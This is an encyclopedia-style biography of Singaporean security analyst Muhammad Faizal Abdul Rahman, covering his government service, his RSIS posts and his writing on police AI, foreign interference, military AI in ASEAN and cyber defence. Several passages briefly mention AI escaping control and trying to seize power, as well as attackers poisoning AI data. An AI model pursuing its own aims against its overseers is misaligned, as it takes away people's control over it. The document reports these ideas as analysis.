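# Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman: career and work on security and technology

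## Who is Muhammad Faizal Abdul Rahman, and what posts has he held?

Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman is a Singaporean security analyst and a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS), a graduate school and think tank within Singapore's Nanyang Technological University. He is a former official of Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs. He has written at RSIS since 2016, at first on terrorism, policing and technology in cities, and since 2022 mainly on cyber security, military uses of artificial intelligence (AI) and defence cooperation in Southeast Asia.

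His name appears in print with and without "bin", which means "son of". Faizal is his own name and Abdul Rahman is his father's, so RSIS calls him Faizal. He is a different person from the politician Muhammad Faishal Ibrahim, and from Faizal bin Yahya of the Institute of Policy Studies, another Singapore think tank.

### RSIS, ASEAN and the defence ministers' meetings

RSIS trains students and does much of its research for governments. In the 2024–2025 academic year, 160 students finished its master's programmes and eight earned doctorates, according to RSIS (2026). The Dutch think tank HCSS, in announcing a visit by an RSIS team, said the school trains diplomats, military officers, journalists, investment bankers and researchers, among others. Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, gave a lecture in September 2026 for RSIS's 30th anniversary (CNA, *RSIS can help reduce risk of miscalculation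 amid geopolitical tensions*, 2026). In *RSIS must help Singapore stay one step ahead*, Devaraj (2026) reported Chan's view that the school's job of giving policymakers "deep, candid and forward-looking analysis" is never done.

Faizal has worked in two of the school's research units. The older is the Institute of Defence and Strategic Studies (IDSS), which dates from 1996, according to an RSIS working paper. The anniversary marks 30 years from that date. IDSS studies armed forces, maritime security, the major powers and relations among the region's states.

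The other is the Centre of Excellence for National Security (CENS), which opened on 1 April 2006 and mostly studies threats that arise inside a country or reach into it. Its stated purpose is to raise "the intellectual capital invested in strategising national security", and it employs both Singaporean and foreign analysts. HCSS noted that CENS works closely with the National Security Coordination Secretariat, part of the Prime Minister's Office, where Faizal once served.

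His later work often refers to two regional bodies. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is the region's main intergovernmental organisation. It is not a military alliance, and its members have not promised to defend one another. The ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) brings together their defence ministers, and the ADMM-Plus adds partner countries from outside the region.

Both meetings, which command no forces, aim to build confidence between militaries and arrange practical cooperation against cross-border threats, as RSIS's *The Future of the ADMM/ADMM-Plus and Defence Diplomacy in the Asia Pacific* explains. It also lists three difficulties: shifting regional politics, wide gaps in capacity between member states, and too many similar forums drawing on the same limited resources. Teo (2025), in *The ADMM-Plus at 15*, likewise found the ADMM-Plus valuable for practical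 cooperation but short of resources and exposed to geopolitical strain. The ADMM held its 20th meeting in Cebu, in the Philippines, in October 2026, and Singapore is to chair ASEAN in 2027.

### Education

Faizal holds a Bachelor of Business Administration, with Merit, from the National University of Singapore and a Master of Science in strategic studies from RSIS. RSIS lists no doctorate for him and gives no year for either degree.

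Policy Forum's *Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman*, an author profile on an Australian policy website, gives the fullest account of his master's degree. He specialised in terrorism studies and wrote his dissertation on the grand strategies of Al Qaeda and the Islamic State. A grand strategy is how a state or movement uses all its political, economic and military means to pursue its long-term aims. Within that subject, he focused on asymmetric warfare, in which a weaker side avoids open battle and strikes where the stronger one is exposed, and on cities as a battlefield for jihadist groups. A good part of his early writing at RSIS is about how police might protect cities.

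He probably wrote the dissertation in 2014 or later, because its subject, the Islamic State, took that name that year. He had the degree by the time his Policy Forum profile was written. The profile is undated, but it accompanies an article from October 2019. He was therefore either near the end of his government service or already on the RSIS staff when he studied for the degree.

### Government service

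Faizal is known to have held four government postings and taken one training course, and only the course has a date. Three of the postings were in homeland security, where RSIS says he spent "many years". The fourth, at the communications ministry, probably came after he joined RSIS.

He carried out and supervised intelligence analysis in the Singapore Police Force. He received several commendations for this work, including the Minister for Home Affairs National Day Award, which Policy Forum links to "operational and analysis efficiency".

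Faizal's second posting was to the National Security Research Centre, where he led a team that researched new trends in domestic security and followed developments in terrorism. The centre was part of the National Security Coordination Secretariat, which coordinates ministries and agencies on security matters that none of them can handle alone.

He was also a deputy director at the Ministry of Home Affairs, where he handled dealings with foreign security counterparts. The ministry is responsible for Singapore's internal security, and together with its agencies, including the police, it is known there as the Home Team. Policy Forum lists this job before the other two, but the most senior post usually comes first, so the listing does not establish the order in which he held them.

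RSIS describes the same years by function and says he led teams in intelligence analysis, international relations and national security analysis. These functions correspond to the police, the ministry and the research centre, so the two accounts agree. However, both are author profiles, which contributors normally supply themselves. Neither gives the years of his awards or the size of his teams.

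He completed the Singapore Police Force Command and Staff Course in 2009. Police forces and armies use such courses to prepare mid-career officers for senior posts, so he had presumably served for some years by then. In October 2021 he lectured on disinformation to the Home Team Senior Command and Staff Course. Policy Forum also credits him with certifications in counter-terrorism, crime prevention and business continuity planning, which covers how an organisation keeps working through an emergency.

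### Research fellow at CENS

By June 2016 Faizal had left government for CENS. His first RSIS commentary, on the security threats of driverless vehicles, was published on 7 June. A second, published on 16 June and covering Singapore's public counter-terrorism campaign, SGSecure, listed him and his co-author Damien Cheong as research fellows at the centre. He may have joined weeks or months earlier, since no announcement of his appointment gives the date.

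CENS at that time divided its work among four programmes, which RSIS's *Research Programmes* sets out:

- The Cyber Programme covered international norms for behaviour in cyberspace, new cyber threats, smart cities, AI and cybercrime.
- The Homeland Defence Programme dealt with the resilience of particular parts of the national security system, mainly through strategic communication and the analysis of social media.
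- The Radicalisation Studies Programme asked how individuals and groups come to accept violence as a legitimate form of protest.
- The Social Resilience Programme studied multiculturalism, citizenship, class and immigration as sources of a society's strength or weakness.

Author notes from 2017 list Faizal under the Homeland Defence Programme, but that name is a poor guide to what he wrote. His subjects that year included surveillance cameras, drones, chatbots and police analysts' use of AI, and most of these were closer to the Cyber Programme's topics of smart cities and AI than to strategic communication. His master's degree would have suited the radicalisation programme just as well.

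The mismatch ended when CENS replaced the two programmes with a single Cyber and Homeland Defence Programme. *Muhammad Faizal bin Abdul Rahman*, an author note on Small Wars Journal, an American site for writing on irregular warfare, lists him in the combined programme. The change had probably happened by November 2019, when the site published his article on police and military special forces in counter-terrorism. CENS now has three component programmes instead of four, which suggests that it merged the two rather than renaming one.

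The combined programme studied how digital technology affects Singapore's security, and RSIS's *Cyber and Homeland Defence Programme* divides the work into three levels. Internationally, it studied cyber norms, information warfare and confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that make states less likely to misread one another. Within Singapore, it examined legislation, the security of "smart nation" projects, and influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to change what people in another country believe or do. At the individual level, it studied big data, AI, the behavioural sciences and the targeting of people through social media. Faizal's writing around 2019 and 2020, on foreign interference, 5G networks and pandemic surveillance, fits this description.

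CENS itself has since moved further in the same direction. RSIS's *CENS’ Role in National Security* now groups its research under cyber security, disinformation and hybrid threats, social resilience and emerging technologies. (A hybrid threat combines military pressure with other means, such as cyber attacks, propaganda and economic coercion.)

RSIS's *Singapore’s Home-Grown Terrorists* (22 March 2021) is the last dated note that places him at CENS. It lists his research interests as cyber and homeland defence, intelligence and counter-terrorism.

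### The communications ministry

Faizal also worked at the Ministry of Communications and Information on issues where digital security and geopolitics overlap. The ministry oversaw Singapore's digital and information policy, and the government renamed it the Ministry of Digital Development and Information in 2024. RSIS mentions this job only briefly and gives no dates.

His time at the ministry most likely fell between late 2021 and late 2022. RSIS's record of his publications and talks has several entries for every year from 2016 onwards, but none between the lecture of 6 October 2021 and a workshop on 3 November 2022. A serving official would have had good reason to stop publishing opinion articles. The Policy Forum profile of about 2019 also supports this dating, since it describes his government postings in some detail but doesn't mention this ministry. Terrorism was a recurring subject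 of his work until 2021. When he resumed, he wrote about cyber security and relations between states, which is close to what RSIS says he did at the ministry.

He may have worked at the communications ministry earlier. His RSIS profile introduces his government service with the words "Prior to RSIS" and mentions the ministry two sentences later, without making clear whether the phrase still applies. A short profile can also omit a short posting. The years 2021 to 2022 are inferred from a gap in his published work, which could have another cause, such as leave or work he did not publish. A dated appointment notice would settle when he worked there.

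### The Regional Security Architecture Programme

When Faizal reappeared in November 2022, he had changed units within RSIS. His earliest items in RSIS's *Regional Security Architecture Programme*, a catalogue of that IDSS programme's work, are a workshop on 3 November and a paper of 7 November on what American and Chinese strategy meant for ASEAN. The workshop alone would be weak evidence of a move, because it was a CENS event at which he chaired a session, but the paper appeared in the IDSS series. RSIS's *Advancing Cyber And Information Security Cooperation In ASEAN* (2023), of 4 January, is the first dated note that explicitly gives his new post, so November 2022 is a close estimate of when he started there.

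"Security architecture" means the alliances, forums and habits of consultation through which the states of a region manage their security. The programme, which began in 2002, studies how these arrangements work in the Asia-Pacific and how they are changing, focusing on ASEAN and the forums it leads. Sinderpal Singh coordinates the small group, and its other resident staff are Faizal, Sarah Teo (whose assessment of the ADMM-Plus appears above) and two associate research fellows, Henrick Tsjeng and Sarah Soh. Nearly all the programme's recent titles on cyber security and AI are by Faizal, while most of its other output concerns diplomacy, the major powers and middle powers such as Japan and South Korea.

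He kept his ties with CENS. In 2024 he and its head, Benjamin Ang, wrote two commentaries on deepfakes and on influence operations that use AI.

Faizal still held the IDSS post at the end of November 2026. The Rabdan Security and Defence Institute (RSDI), a think tank in Abu Dhabi, published his *Preserving ASEAN’s Strategic Autonomy Amid Pressures in the Strategic Landscape* on 30 November, and its author line gives his position as research fellow in the Regional Security Architecture Programme. The Geopolitics' *Muhammad Faizal Bin Abdul Rahman*, which accompanies a December 2025 article, lists the same post. His unit and subjects changed over ten years, but every dated note from 2016 onwards gives his rank as research fellow, one step above associate research fellow and below senior fellow.

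It is doubtful that he was also affiliated with the Science and Technology Studies Programme, which RSIS ran from 2017 to 2020. His name comes first on the programme's staff page, RSIS's *Programme Staff*, but the website seems to fill that page from the same staff directory as the school's general list, RSIS's *Faculty and Research*. The next four names on the programme's page belong to a scholar of Islamic law, a specialist in American elections, Benjamin Ang of CENS and a historian of the Cold War in Southeast Asia, in exactly the same order as on the general list. None of his dated author notes mentions the programme.

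## What did he argue about technology and homeland security from 2016 to 2021?

In his early writing at RSIS, Faizal took up one new technology after another, asking how a police force could use it and how a criminal or terrorist could. These are questions an intelligence officer would ask, and they reflect his years in the police and the home affairs ministry. RSIS's list of his publications includes pieces on driverless vehicles and security drones in June 2016, police robots that October, surveillance cameras that December, police analysts in June 2017 and chatbots in October 2017. From 2018 he wrote more about fake news and foreign interference, where the adversary is often a state.

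Most of these pieces are short commentaries for policymakers. They draw on news reports, other people's research and manufacturers' descriptions, and he ran no experiments. He gives much the same advice throughout, that police should adopt the technology, keep people working alongside it and expect someone to try to hack it or find ways around it.

### Robots and cameras

Faizal opened RSIS's *Robocops* (October 2016) with a case from that July, when police in Dallas killed a gunman with an explosive carried by a bomb disposal robot. It was reportedly the first lethal use of a robot in law enforcement. He thought the ethical questions it raised would matter most in countries with a lot of gun violence. In countries with little crime, he expected robots to patrol and gather information alongside officers. He cited Cornell University's finding, from research on a robot called mObi, that a guard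 robot limited to surveillance deterred people only when a human accompanied it.

He also listed problems that police would have to settle first, including who is responsible if a robot's taser stops a person's heart or a fault hurts a bystander. People may find a moving camera more intrusive than a fixed one, and an attacker could steal the robot's data or take control of it. He expected the fully autonomous "Robocop" to remain fiction for the foreseeable future.

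He next wrote about "smart CCTV", surveillance cameras with software that recognises faces, objects and behaviour. In RSIS's *Smart CCTVs* (December 2016), he noted that hackers had broken into a police camera system in Singapore during the 2015 Southeast Asian Games. Cameras had also failed to prevent the Bastille Day attack in Nice, which had so many that it was called the "CCTV capital" of France. He wrote that the software could flag a possible threat but could not yet judge a suspect's intent or capability. Officers who relied on it too heavily might become less alert and talk less to people on the street.

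He wrote less about privacy, which he treated mainly as a matter of winning public consent. He thought a law like Britain's Data Protection Act would ease concerns, and that good relations between police and residents would help the public accept that the cameras were necessary.

He expanded the commentary into a policy report, RSIS's *Smart CCTVs for Secure Cities* (August 2017). He wrote that the cameras extend the reach of a limited police force, support patrols, make up for human limitations and help in emergencies. The risks he identified were cyber attacks, adversaries who adapt, operational surprises and overreliance. Faizal recommended that police plan to recover from cyber attacks rather than count on deterring them, train officers in new skills and rehearse plausible scenarios before relying on the cameras. He also wanted closer partnerships with residents and private security firms.

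The report's most distinctive claim is that police should regard smart cameras as "partners", not just tools, because the cameras run on AI. This fits poorly with the report's warning about overreliance, since an officer is more likely to defer to a partner than to question it.

### Why AI would not replace police analysts

Police intelligence analysts piece together records, reports and tips to work out where threats lie. In *Artificial Intelligence: Why It Won't Displace Police Analysts*, an RSIS commentary of 1 June 2017, Faizal argued that fears that AI would take their jobs were "presently unfounded". He first acknowledged that PredPol, a crime prediction program used by the Los Angeles police, had reportedly done better than the force's experienced analysts. He also accepted that AI can process far more data than a person and find complex or obscure patterns.

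He argued for keeping human analysts because he considered intelligence analysis too important to hand over entirely to a machine. AI could make sense of many aspects of human behaviour but not all, and a system that learns can learn the wrong things. His example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up racist rants. A similar failure in police work could lead a force to misjudge a threat and deploy its officers badly.

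Informants can tell police about a criminal's motives, unreported crimes and "clean skins", people with no criminal record. A database may hold none of this, so an analyst has to combine the AI's assessment with what human sources say. Faizal made a similar point to the press that week. RSIS's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Fight Crime and Terror* (2017) reproduces the news item, which described plans to spend up to $528 million, or 22 per cent of Singapore's technology budget for the year, on security. "The other 'sensors' are people," he said, pointing to the SGSecure app, which the public can use to report suspicious incidents and objects.

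Adversaries can also tamper with the data. Criminals who know that police software draws on large databases and public information can plant false material to avoid detection. Faizal expected the judgement and intuition of experienced analysts to provide some protection against this.

He doubted that the public would let machines decide whom the police should suspect. He cited reports that Chicago police had used a program called Beware to produce a "heat list" of suspects, which raised concerns about racial discrimination and false positives. He seems to have mixed up two systems. Beware was a commercial threat-scoring product best known for its use in Fresno, California, and a separate algorithm produced Chicago's list.

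From all this he concluded that people must oversee the AI, and that police forces therefore need to keep their analysts' knowledge and experience. He proposed two roles for them:

- **Auditing the algorithms.** Analysts would double as "algorithmists", internal auditors who promote good practice in the use of AI and check its assessments for accuracy.
- **Researching the causes of threats.** They would study the economic, demographic, cross-border and geographical factors behind crime. Their findings would add context to the AI's results or suggest what it should analyse next.

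He also wanted analysts to help build the systems, citing a University of Gothenburg study on the value of analysts' insights in training software to read police reports. The commentary does not cover how many analysts a police force would need for this work, or whether people trained to study criminals could learn to audit software.

### How the argument has held up

The commentary predicted that analysts would keep their jobs and argued that people must check what AI produces. Later events support the argument much more clearly than the prediction.

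The best recent evidence on checking AI output comes from England. *Will AI tools make better police officers?* (Karanasios and Federico Iannacci, 2026) describes how West Midlands Police stopped fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from attending a match in Birmingham in November 2025. The force based its case partly on false information from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, including a past match against West Ham United that never took place. Senior officers repeated this information in safety meetings and in evidence to Members of Parliament. A parliamentary committee found that the force had trusted it without proper scrutiny, and the police complaints body opened an investigation.

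The case bears out Faizal's warning that a bad AI assessment can distort a police operation. It also shows that his remedy of keeping experienced staff is not enough unless someone has the specific job of checking the information, since people handled it at every stage and still passed it on. His "algorithmist" comes close to that role. Faizal worried about misread behaviour and planted data, but he did not discuss the kind of error that occurred here, in which Copilot invented an event.

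British police chiefs have since adopted a similar principle in their national council's covenant on AI, which requires AI to support human judgement and not replace it. Karanasios and Iannacci welcome the rule but warn that it can backfire if officers treat the software's recommendations as objective truth. The need for checking is also likely to grow. In August 2025 the British government announced a prototype system for predicting crime, with £4 million of initial funding. The system draws on data from police, local councils and social services, and the government plans to extend it nationwide by 2030.

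The forecast about jobs is harder to judge, partly because "presently unfounded" described 2017 and set no date by which the fears might come true. The British cases don't show whether forces now employ more or fewer analysts, and the covenant records police chiefs' intentions, not their hiring. PredPol is weak evidence either way because the Los Angeles police stopped using it in 2020.

*Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an article in the Singapore civil service's ETHOS about the Home Team's use of the technology, took much the same position as Faizal, stating that AI "cannot entirely replace humans". But it also described a firefighting robot that could cut a crew from four people to three. A police force could likewise insist on human oversight and still employ fewer analysts.

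He based his argument partly on the immaturity of AI, writing that its capacity to learn "still needs to be honed". That reason weakens as AI improves. His points about informants and planted data depend less on the state of the technology, because even a more capable system cannot analyse a crime that nobody has recorded.

### Chatbots, surveillance and bias

Faizal and V S Suguna, a CENS colleague, wrote about criminal uses of AI in *Chatbots* (2017). Criminals and terrorists already used the internet to find victims, communicate in secret and radicalise people. Faizal and Suguna thought it might be only a matter of time before such groups adopted chatbots too.

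Two months later, in RSIS's *Smart Security* (December 2017), he went further than before on police surveillance, arguing that police and security firms should use AI to prevent attacks as well as to patrol more cheaply. He was thinking of attackers who act alone with a knife or a vehicle and often attract no suspicion until they strike. Private firms already ran cameras and drones in public places. He wanted these systems to pass signs of a planned attack to the police quickly, and he thought police would need wider real-time access to them, "either on a voluntary or mandatory basis".

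He recognised that this could lead to "automated discrimination", in which AI repeats human prejudice, and he described two ways it could happen. Programmers may build their own biases into an algorithm, which then raises false alarms about innocent people. He mentioned CloudWalk, a Chinese company whose system was meant to alert police to likely offenders based on their faces, behaviour and movements. Software may also learn biases about race, neighbourhood or former offenders from historical crime records and reproduce them. The "black box" effect of machine learning makes both problems harder to correct because the people affected may be unable to understand how the system reached its result.

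In June he had mentioned discrimination mainly as a reason the public might distrust police AI, but by December he treated it as a fault in the systems themselves. Two British examples support the later view. Karanasios and Iannacci report that a tool used by Durham police overestimated how likely people were to reoffend and used discriminatory datasets. The Metropolitan Police has since dropped its Gang Matrix, a database of alleged gang members that unfairly labelled young black men as high-risk.

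Faizal recommended finding out how the algorithms work, rethinking how police collect and use data, and considering the effect on a community before acting on the results. On the last point, he noted that police could respond to a prediction with enforcement or social development. These aims are sensible, but they mostly concern the software. He suggested no limits on police access to private cameras, although such access was the boldest proposal in the piece.

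In January 2021, Singapore's government confirmed that police could use data from TraceTogether, its Covid-19 contact-tracing system, in criminal investigations. The title of an article by Faizal that RSIS lists for the same week makes his view clear: "Why Data, Including Those From TraceTogether, Is Vital in Policing and Keeping Singapore Safe".

### Foreign interference

In RSIS's *Defending Singapore Against Foreign Interference* (September 2019), Faizal defined foreign interference as a state's deliberate, covert and deceptive use of its influence to affect another state's politics and policies. He did not object to influence itself, which states build openly through diplomacy, aid and technology transfers. He wanted Singapore to protect its infrastructure and information by diversifying its suppliers and strengthening its cyber defences against insiders. He proposed protecting its ideas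 and individuals by teaching people to assess information critically and gathering better intelligence on states that court politicians and officials. He developed these ideas in two 2020 reports with five CENS colleagues. *Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* extended the definition to non-state actors and urged governments to set clear "red lines". RSIS's *Countermeasures Against Foreign Interference* advised governments to study the adversary's aims and their own weaknesses, set goals and form a task force before countering particular tactics.

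*Cases of Foreign Interference in Asia* notes the main objection, that governments may use accusations of foreign interference as a pretext to silence critics at home. Activists raised this in September 2019, when Singapore's home affairs minister was calling for new laws. The two reports partly answer the objection by saying that interference requires hostile intent and deception, that governments should define the limits in advance, and that they must not mistake legitimate foreign activity for interference. These conditions reduce the danger but do not remove it. The reports acknowledge that evidence is "often murky" and definitions "fluid", and the government making the accusation may also be the target of the criticism. The Ministry of Home Affairs later listed the *Countermeasures* report as further reading on *Foreign Interference*, a page supporting its 2021 Bill on the subject. Officials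 therefore knew the work, but the listing does not establish that it shaped the Bill.

### "Rogue AI" in smart homes

Faizal combined his interests in devices and hostile states in "Smart Homes: Where Rogue AI and Robots could Impair Security", a chapter in Khader, Chai and Neo's *Introduction to Cyber Forensic Psychology* (2021). The book's editors worked at the Home Team's behavioural sciences centre. Faizal mostly uses "rogue AI" to mean a household device or robot that an attacker has hijacked or corrupted. In discussions of AI risk, the term usually means a system that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

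He describes two ways to do this. An attacker can alter the data or physical surroundings a machine relies on for information, so that it detects something that isn't there or misses something that is. An attacker can also use "adversarial AI", which in this chapter means hostile software that learns about its target and adapts to avoid detection. He also mentions machines that escape control, citing a 1977 horror film and a warning from Stephen Hawking, but his main concern there is that an attacker's software might spread or do damage beyond what the attacker intended, as the WannaCry ransomware may have done in 2017.

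He ranks attackers by motive, from least to most dangerous: curious hackers, people seeking personal gain, terrorists, and states. He argues that a state might attack homes because a country's strength lies in its people. If their homes became unsafe, they could lose faith in the government and even press it to surrender. He compares this with the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

The evidence for the technical risk is solid. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over thousands of household devices and used them to disrupt major websites, and security researchers later hacked a home robot and made it attack a tomato with a screwdriver. The claim about surrender has much less support, because he gives no example of a state attacking homes in this way. He also accepts that terrorism was the least likely motive at the time, because terrorists lacked the skills and known cyber attacks had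 not caused physical harm.

He proposes two layers of defence. The first, "deterrence by disruption", uses AI to spot unusual activity and sets up decoy systems, called honeypots, to lure attackers and study their methods. The second, "deterrence by denial", aims to make a successful attack hardly worth the effort. It relies mainly on residents, who should expect an attack sooner or later and know how to manage for a while with very little technology.

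## What has he argued about AI and cyber security in Southeast Asia since 2022?

Since his move to IDSS, Faizal has written less about police and more about armed forces and the governments that command them. Much of his work on AI responds to a joint statement on cooperation over AI in the defence sector, which the ASEAN Defence Ministers' Meeting (ADMM) adopted on 26 February 2025 at a retreat in Penang, Malaysia. The statement was the ADMM's first on military AI, according to *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence Zaqy Mohamad* (2025), which the Singaporean minister gave in Seoul that September.

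### The joint statement of February 2025

In the text that ASEAN (2025) published, the ministers committed themselves to four things:

- promoting the responsible use of AI in defence, on the principle that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines"
- promoting cooperation that narrows the gaps in AI between member states, for instance through training, joint research and transfers of technology on agreed terms
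- developing their shared knowledge of AI through existing bodies, including the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network and the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence (ACICE)
- encouraging the ADMM-Plus working groups to bring AI into their work "where appropriate"

ACICE, which opened in Singapore in 2023, appears in nearly everything Faizal has written on these subjects. ASEAN's militaries use it to share information about cyber attacks and disinformation and to train their staff.

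The ministers acknowledged that their forces were already adopting AI, and listed an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks. But the statement is a declaration of intent. The ministers set no deadlines, ruled out no weapons and created no way to check on one another, so a member could do very little and still claim to be following it. Faizal's two papers on the statement that year are both about what should come next.

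### Staying useful in order to stay united

In *Harnessing Emerging Technologies in Defence* (9 May 2025), Faizal interpreted the ministers' language about inclusivity as partly about ASEAN's unity. He reasoned that ASEAN must be useful to stay relevant, and that its relevance gives members a practical reason to stay united while competition between the major powers pulls them apart. New technology could add to the strain, because countries that lead in it want different rules from those that import it, but it also gives ASEAN a chance to do something its members need.

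He identified three areas where technology might help. The first is ASEAN's collective voice. ASEAN's influence comes from setting agendas and convening meetings, and Faizal thought this required a shared identity. He suggested that military officers use digital platforms, such as ASEAN's online archive of cultural heritage, to keep up personal ties between meetings. The second is how ASEAN's institutions work. Commercial generative AI could write harder crisis scenarios for tabletop exercises, and a chatbot could make the ADMM's website easier to use.

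The third is member states' preparedness. Drones could search for survivors and deliver supplies after a disaster, and 3D printers could make critical parts on site. Drones could also help militaries respond when undersea cables or pipelines fail, and a regional platform could share reports of such incidents.

These proposals are much smaller than the problem he set out to address. A better website, for example, will not keep governments united when they disagree about China. Undersea cables are his strongest example, because several countries can depend on the same cable and all gain from a quick repair. Ministers had already discussed cooperation on undersea infrastructure at their retreat in February, so the idea was not his alone.

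### How military AI could lead to escalation

Faizal turned to the dangers in *AI in Defence* (2025), published on 29 August. He divided the effects of AI into three dimensions:

- **Organisational:** AI changes how armed forces think and prepare. The US Cyber Command had asked for money to develop its AI roadmap, and China was using DeepSeek's AI for non-combat tasks and combat simulations.
- **Operational:** AI changes intelligence, tactics and the conduct of war. Singapore's armed forces had just announced that new soldiers would learn to operate drones, a lesson they took from Ukraine.
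- **Strategic:** AI changes the balance of power. Countries that export military AI and shape its standards gain influence over the countries that buy it.

His main case was the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. He described two ways AI could make such a conflict worse. One is through disinformation, which spread widely on both sides and included deepfakes, AI-generated video or audio that imitates real people. A government that believes false material may misjudge its opponent and escalate, in the worst case to a nuclear crisis. Disinformation can also keep hostility alive after the fighting stops.

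The other is through cheap drones. Both sides used drone swarms and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. These weapons could overwhelm air defences and strike across the border without risking a pilot. Because such attacks are cheaper and carry less political risk, governments may order them more often, and any one of them could set off a larger confrontation, even if it looks restrained.

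The conflict is better evidence that these conditions exist than that they cause escalation. Faizal did not identify any decision that a deepfake changed, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire within days. The argument about drones is easier to accept because it depends only on leaders using force more readily when they have less to lose.

He then named three risks for ASEAN to monitor. People may lose control of the AI they use. Guardrails may fall behind the technology, allowing uses of military AI that violate international law or the principles of the ASEAN Charter. Attackers may compromise the data and digital infrastructure that AI depends on.

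His concern about loss of control was that poorly supervised AI would lead one state to misread another, resulting in "misperception that could affect international relations". This is narrower than what the phrase often means in debates about AI, and he was not describing a system that escapes its operators and pursues its own aims. Adam Leong Kok Wey of Malaysia's National Defence University did raise that possibility the same week at a meeting of ASEAN defence institutes. He warned that AI "may one day surpass human control" and try to seize power, according to NADI's *Chairman’s Report of Track II Network of ASEAN Defence and Security Institutions* (2025).

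Official thinking in Singapore has since moved a little closer to the second meaning. In his Seoul speech, Zaqy Mohamad said that "technology is a tool". By July 2026, Singapore was warning that technology was becoming an actor in its own right (CNA, *Singapore warns technology becoming 'actor in its own right'*, 2026). If military systems make more decisions themselves, Faizal's version of the risk becomes more serious, because a rival would find it harder to tell whether a government intended what its machines did.

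His remedies mostly use bodies that ASEAN already has:

- ADMM bodies would monitor the risks of AI, and each country's representatives would pass their analysis to the right departments at home.
- Defence officials would hold exchanges with ASEAN's civilian working group on AI governance, and with its civilian cyber response team.
- The ADMM-Plus working groups would include AI in their exercises. A maritime exercise could test software that predicts a vessel's intent from its behaviour, as well as the use of sea drones to patrol large areas.
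- Lessons from the exercises would feed into confidence-building measures. States might give notice before deploying drones near maritime borders and agree on a minimum level of human oversight.

The last item applies his 2017 case for human oversight of police AI to relations between states. It is also the least developed. Faizal did not say what the minimum should be, and governments could mean very different things by it. One might require an officer to approve every strike, while another might require only that an officer be able to switch the system off.

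### Deepfakes and influence operations

Faizal had written about the information side of this problem a year earlier, in his two commentaries with Benjamin Ang, which reflect the technology of 2024. In *Deepfakes and the Dangers to National Security and Defence* (2024), they discussed a fake audio recording in which President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. of the Philippines seemed to order his forces to respond to Chinese attacks in the South China Sea. They thought it could have raised tensions enough to cause an unintended conflict. They also noted that deepfakes of Singapore's former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong had first shown him promoting a cryptocurrency scheme and later commenting on foreign affairs.

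It is hard to establish who is behind a cyber attack or a fake, so a third party could use one to turn two neighbours against each other. Ang and Faizal considered a pact like the 2015 one in which China and Russia promised not to attack each other in cyberspace. They concluded that such pacts might not be possible in Southeast Asia because ASEAN is not an alliance. Instead, they recommended that the region's cyber defenders keep in regular contact through ACICE so they could warn one another of attempts to sow distrust.

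The second commentary, *Enhancing ASEAN Cooperation Against AI-Powered Cyber Influence Operations* (2024), followed OpenAI's discovery that an operation probably linked to Iran had used ChatGPT to write divisive articles about the US presidential election. The authors argued that generative AI was putting propaganda within reach of weaker forces, as commercial drones had done with air power. They judged that existing tools could not reliably detect deepfakes and warned that growing distrust might lead people to dismiss genuine recordings as fake. They wanted ASEAN's militaries to make fuller use of ACICE's Malware Information Sharing Platform.

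By June 2026, Faizal had also warned in *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace* (2026) of a growing risk that the most advanced AI models could create malware and speed up cyber attacks. He saw this as a further reason for militaries to coordinate their responses through the platform.

### Advanced Persistent Defence

In *Securing ASEAN Cyberspace*, published on 30 June, Faizal argues for "Advanced Persistent Defence". He adapted the term from "advanced persistent threat", which means a skilled and well-resourced group, often linked to a state, that breaks into a network and stays there undetected. An organisation that practises Advanced Persistent Defence collects and shares intelligence to assess threats, searches its own systems for intruders, and limits the damage when it finds an attack. Faizal presents this more as a mindset that requires constant vigilance and close coordination than as a new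 technique.

His model is Singapore's response to UNC3886, a group that had infiltrated the country's telecommunications sector. He and Audrey Chairunnisa, a student research assistant, described the response in an RSIS commentary that April. Singapore publicly named the group in July 2025, using the security company Mandiant's label for it. It did not accuse any state, although Western security firms believe the group is state-backed. In February 2026 the government revealed that it had run an 11-month operation, Cyber Guardian, against the group, which had targeted all four of the country's major telecommunications companies. Military cyber units supported the civilian agencies. The government had also announced in 2025 that it would share classified threat intelligence with critical infrastructure operators.

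In April the two authors cited this operation and Singapore's action against cybercriminals as proof that the country could "detect, deter, and deny" cyber threats. The UNC3886 case best supports the claim about detection. Singapore found the intruders and worked to contain them, but it had not deterred them from entering the network.

Faizal's main concern in June was that ASEAN has no equivalent of this cooperation between civilians and soldiers. It has two separate groups of cyber responders, both hosted by Singapore. The ASEAN Regional Computer Emergency Response Team, which began work in October 2024, reports to the digital ministers and is strictly civilian. ACICE belongs to the defence ministers, and its malware platform and Telegram channel serve only the militaries. An attacker can move from a civilian network to a military one, while the people defending those networks may work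 separately. Faizal attributes this divide to a lack of trust and to differences in how the two groups think about cyberspace.

He proposes three steps. The civilian team could cooperate with member states' military response teams, with each side keeping its own mandate. Militaries could adopt the United Nations' 11 norms of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace as a common framework, using ASEAN's existing checklist. They could also build ACICE's channels into their plans for responding to cross-border attacks.

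The paper does not resolve a weakness in its comparison with Singapore. In Singapore, one government could direct both the military and civilian agencies, and it was willing to share classified intelligence. No one has that authority across ASEAN, and ACICE's two channels carry only unclassified information. Faizal recognises that members differ in resources and in how far they can adopt his approach, but more money would not remove their reluctance to share secrets with one another.

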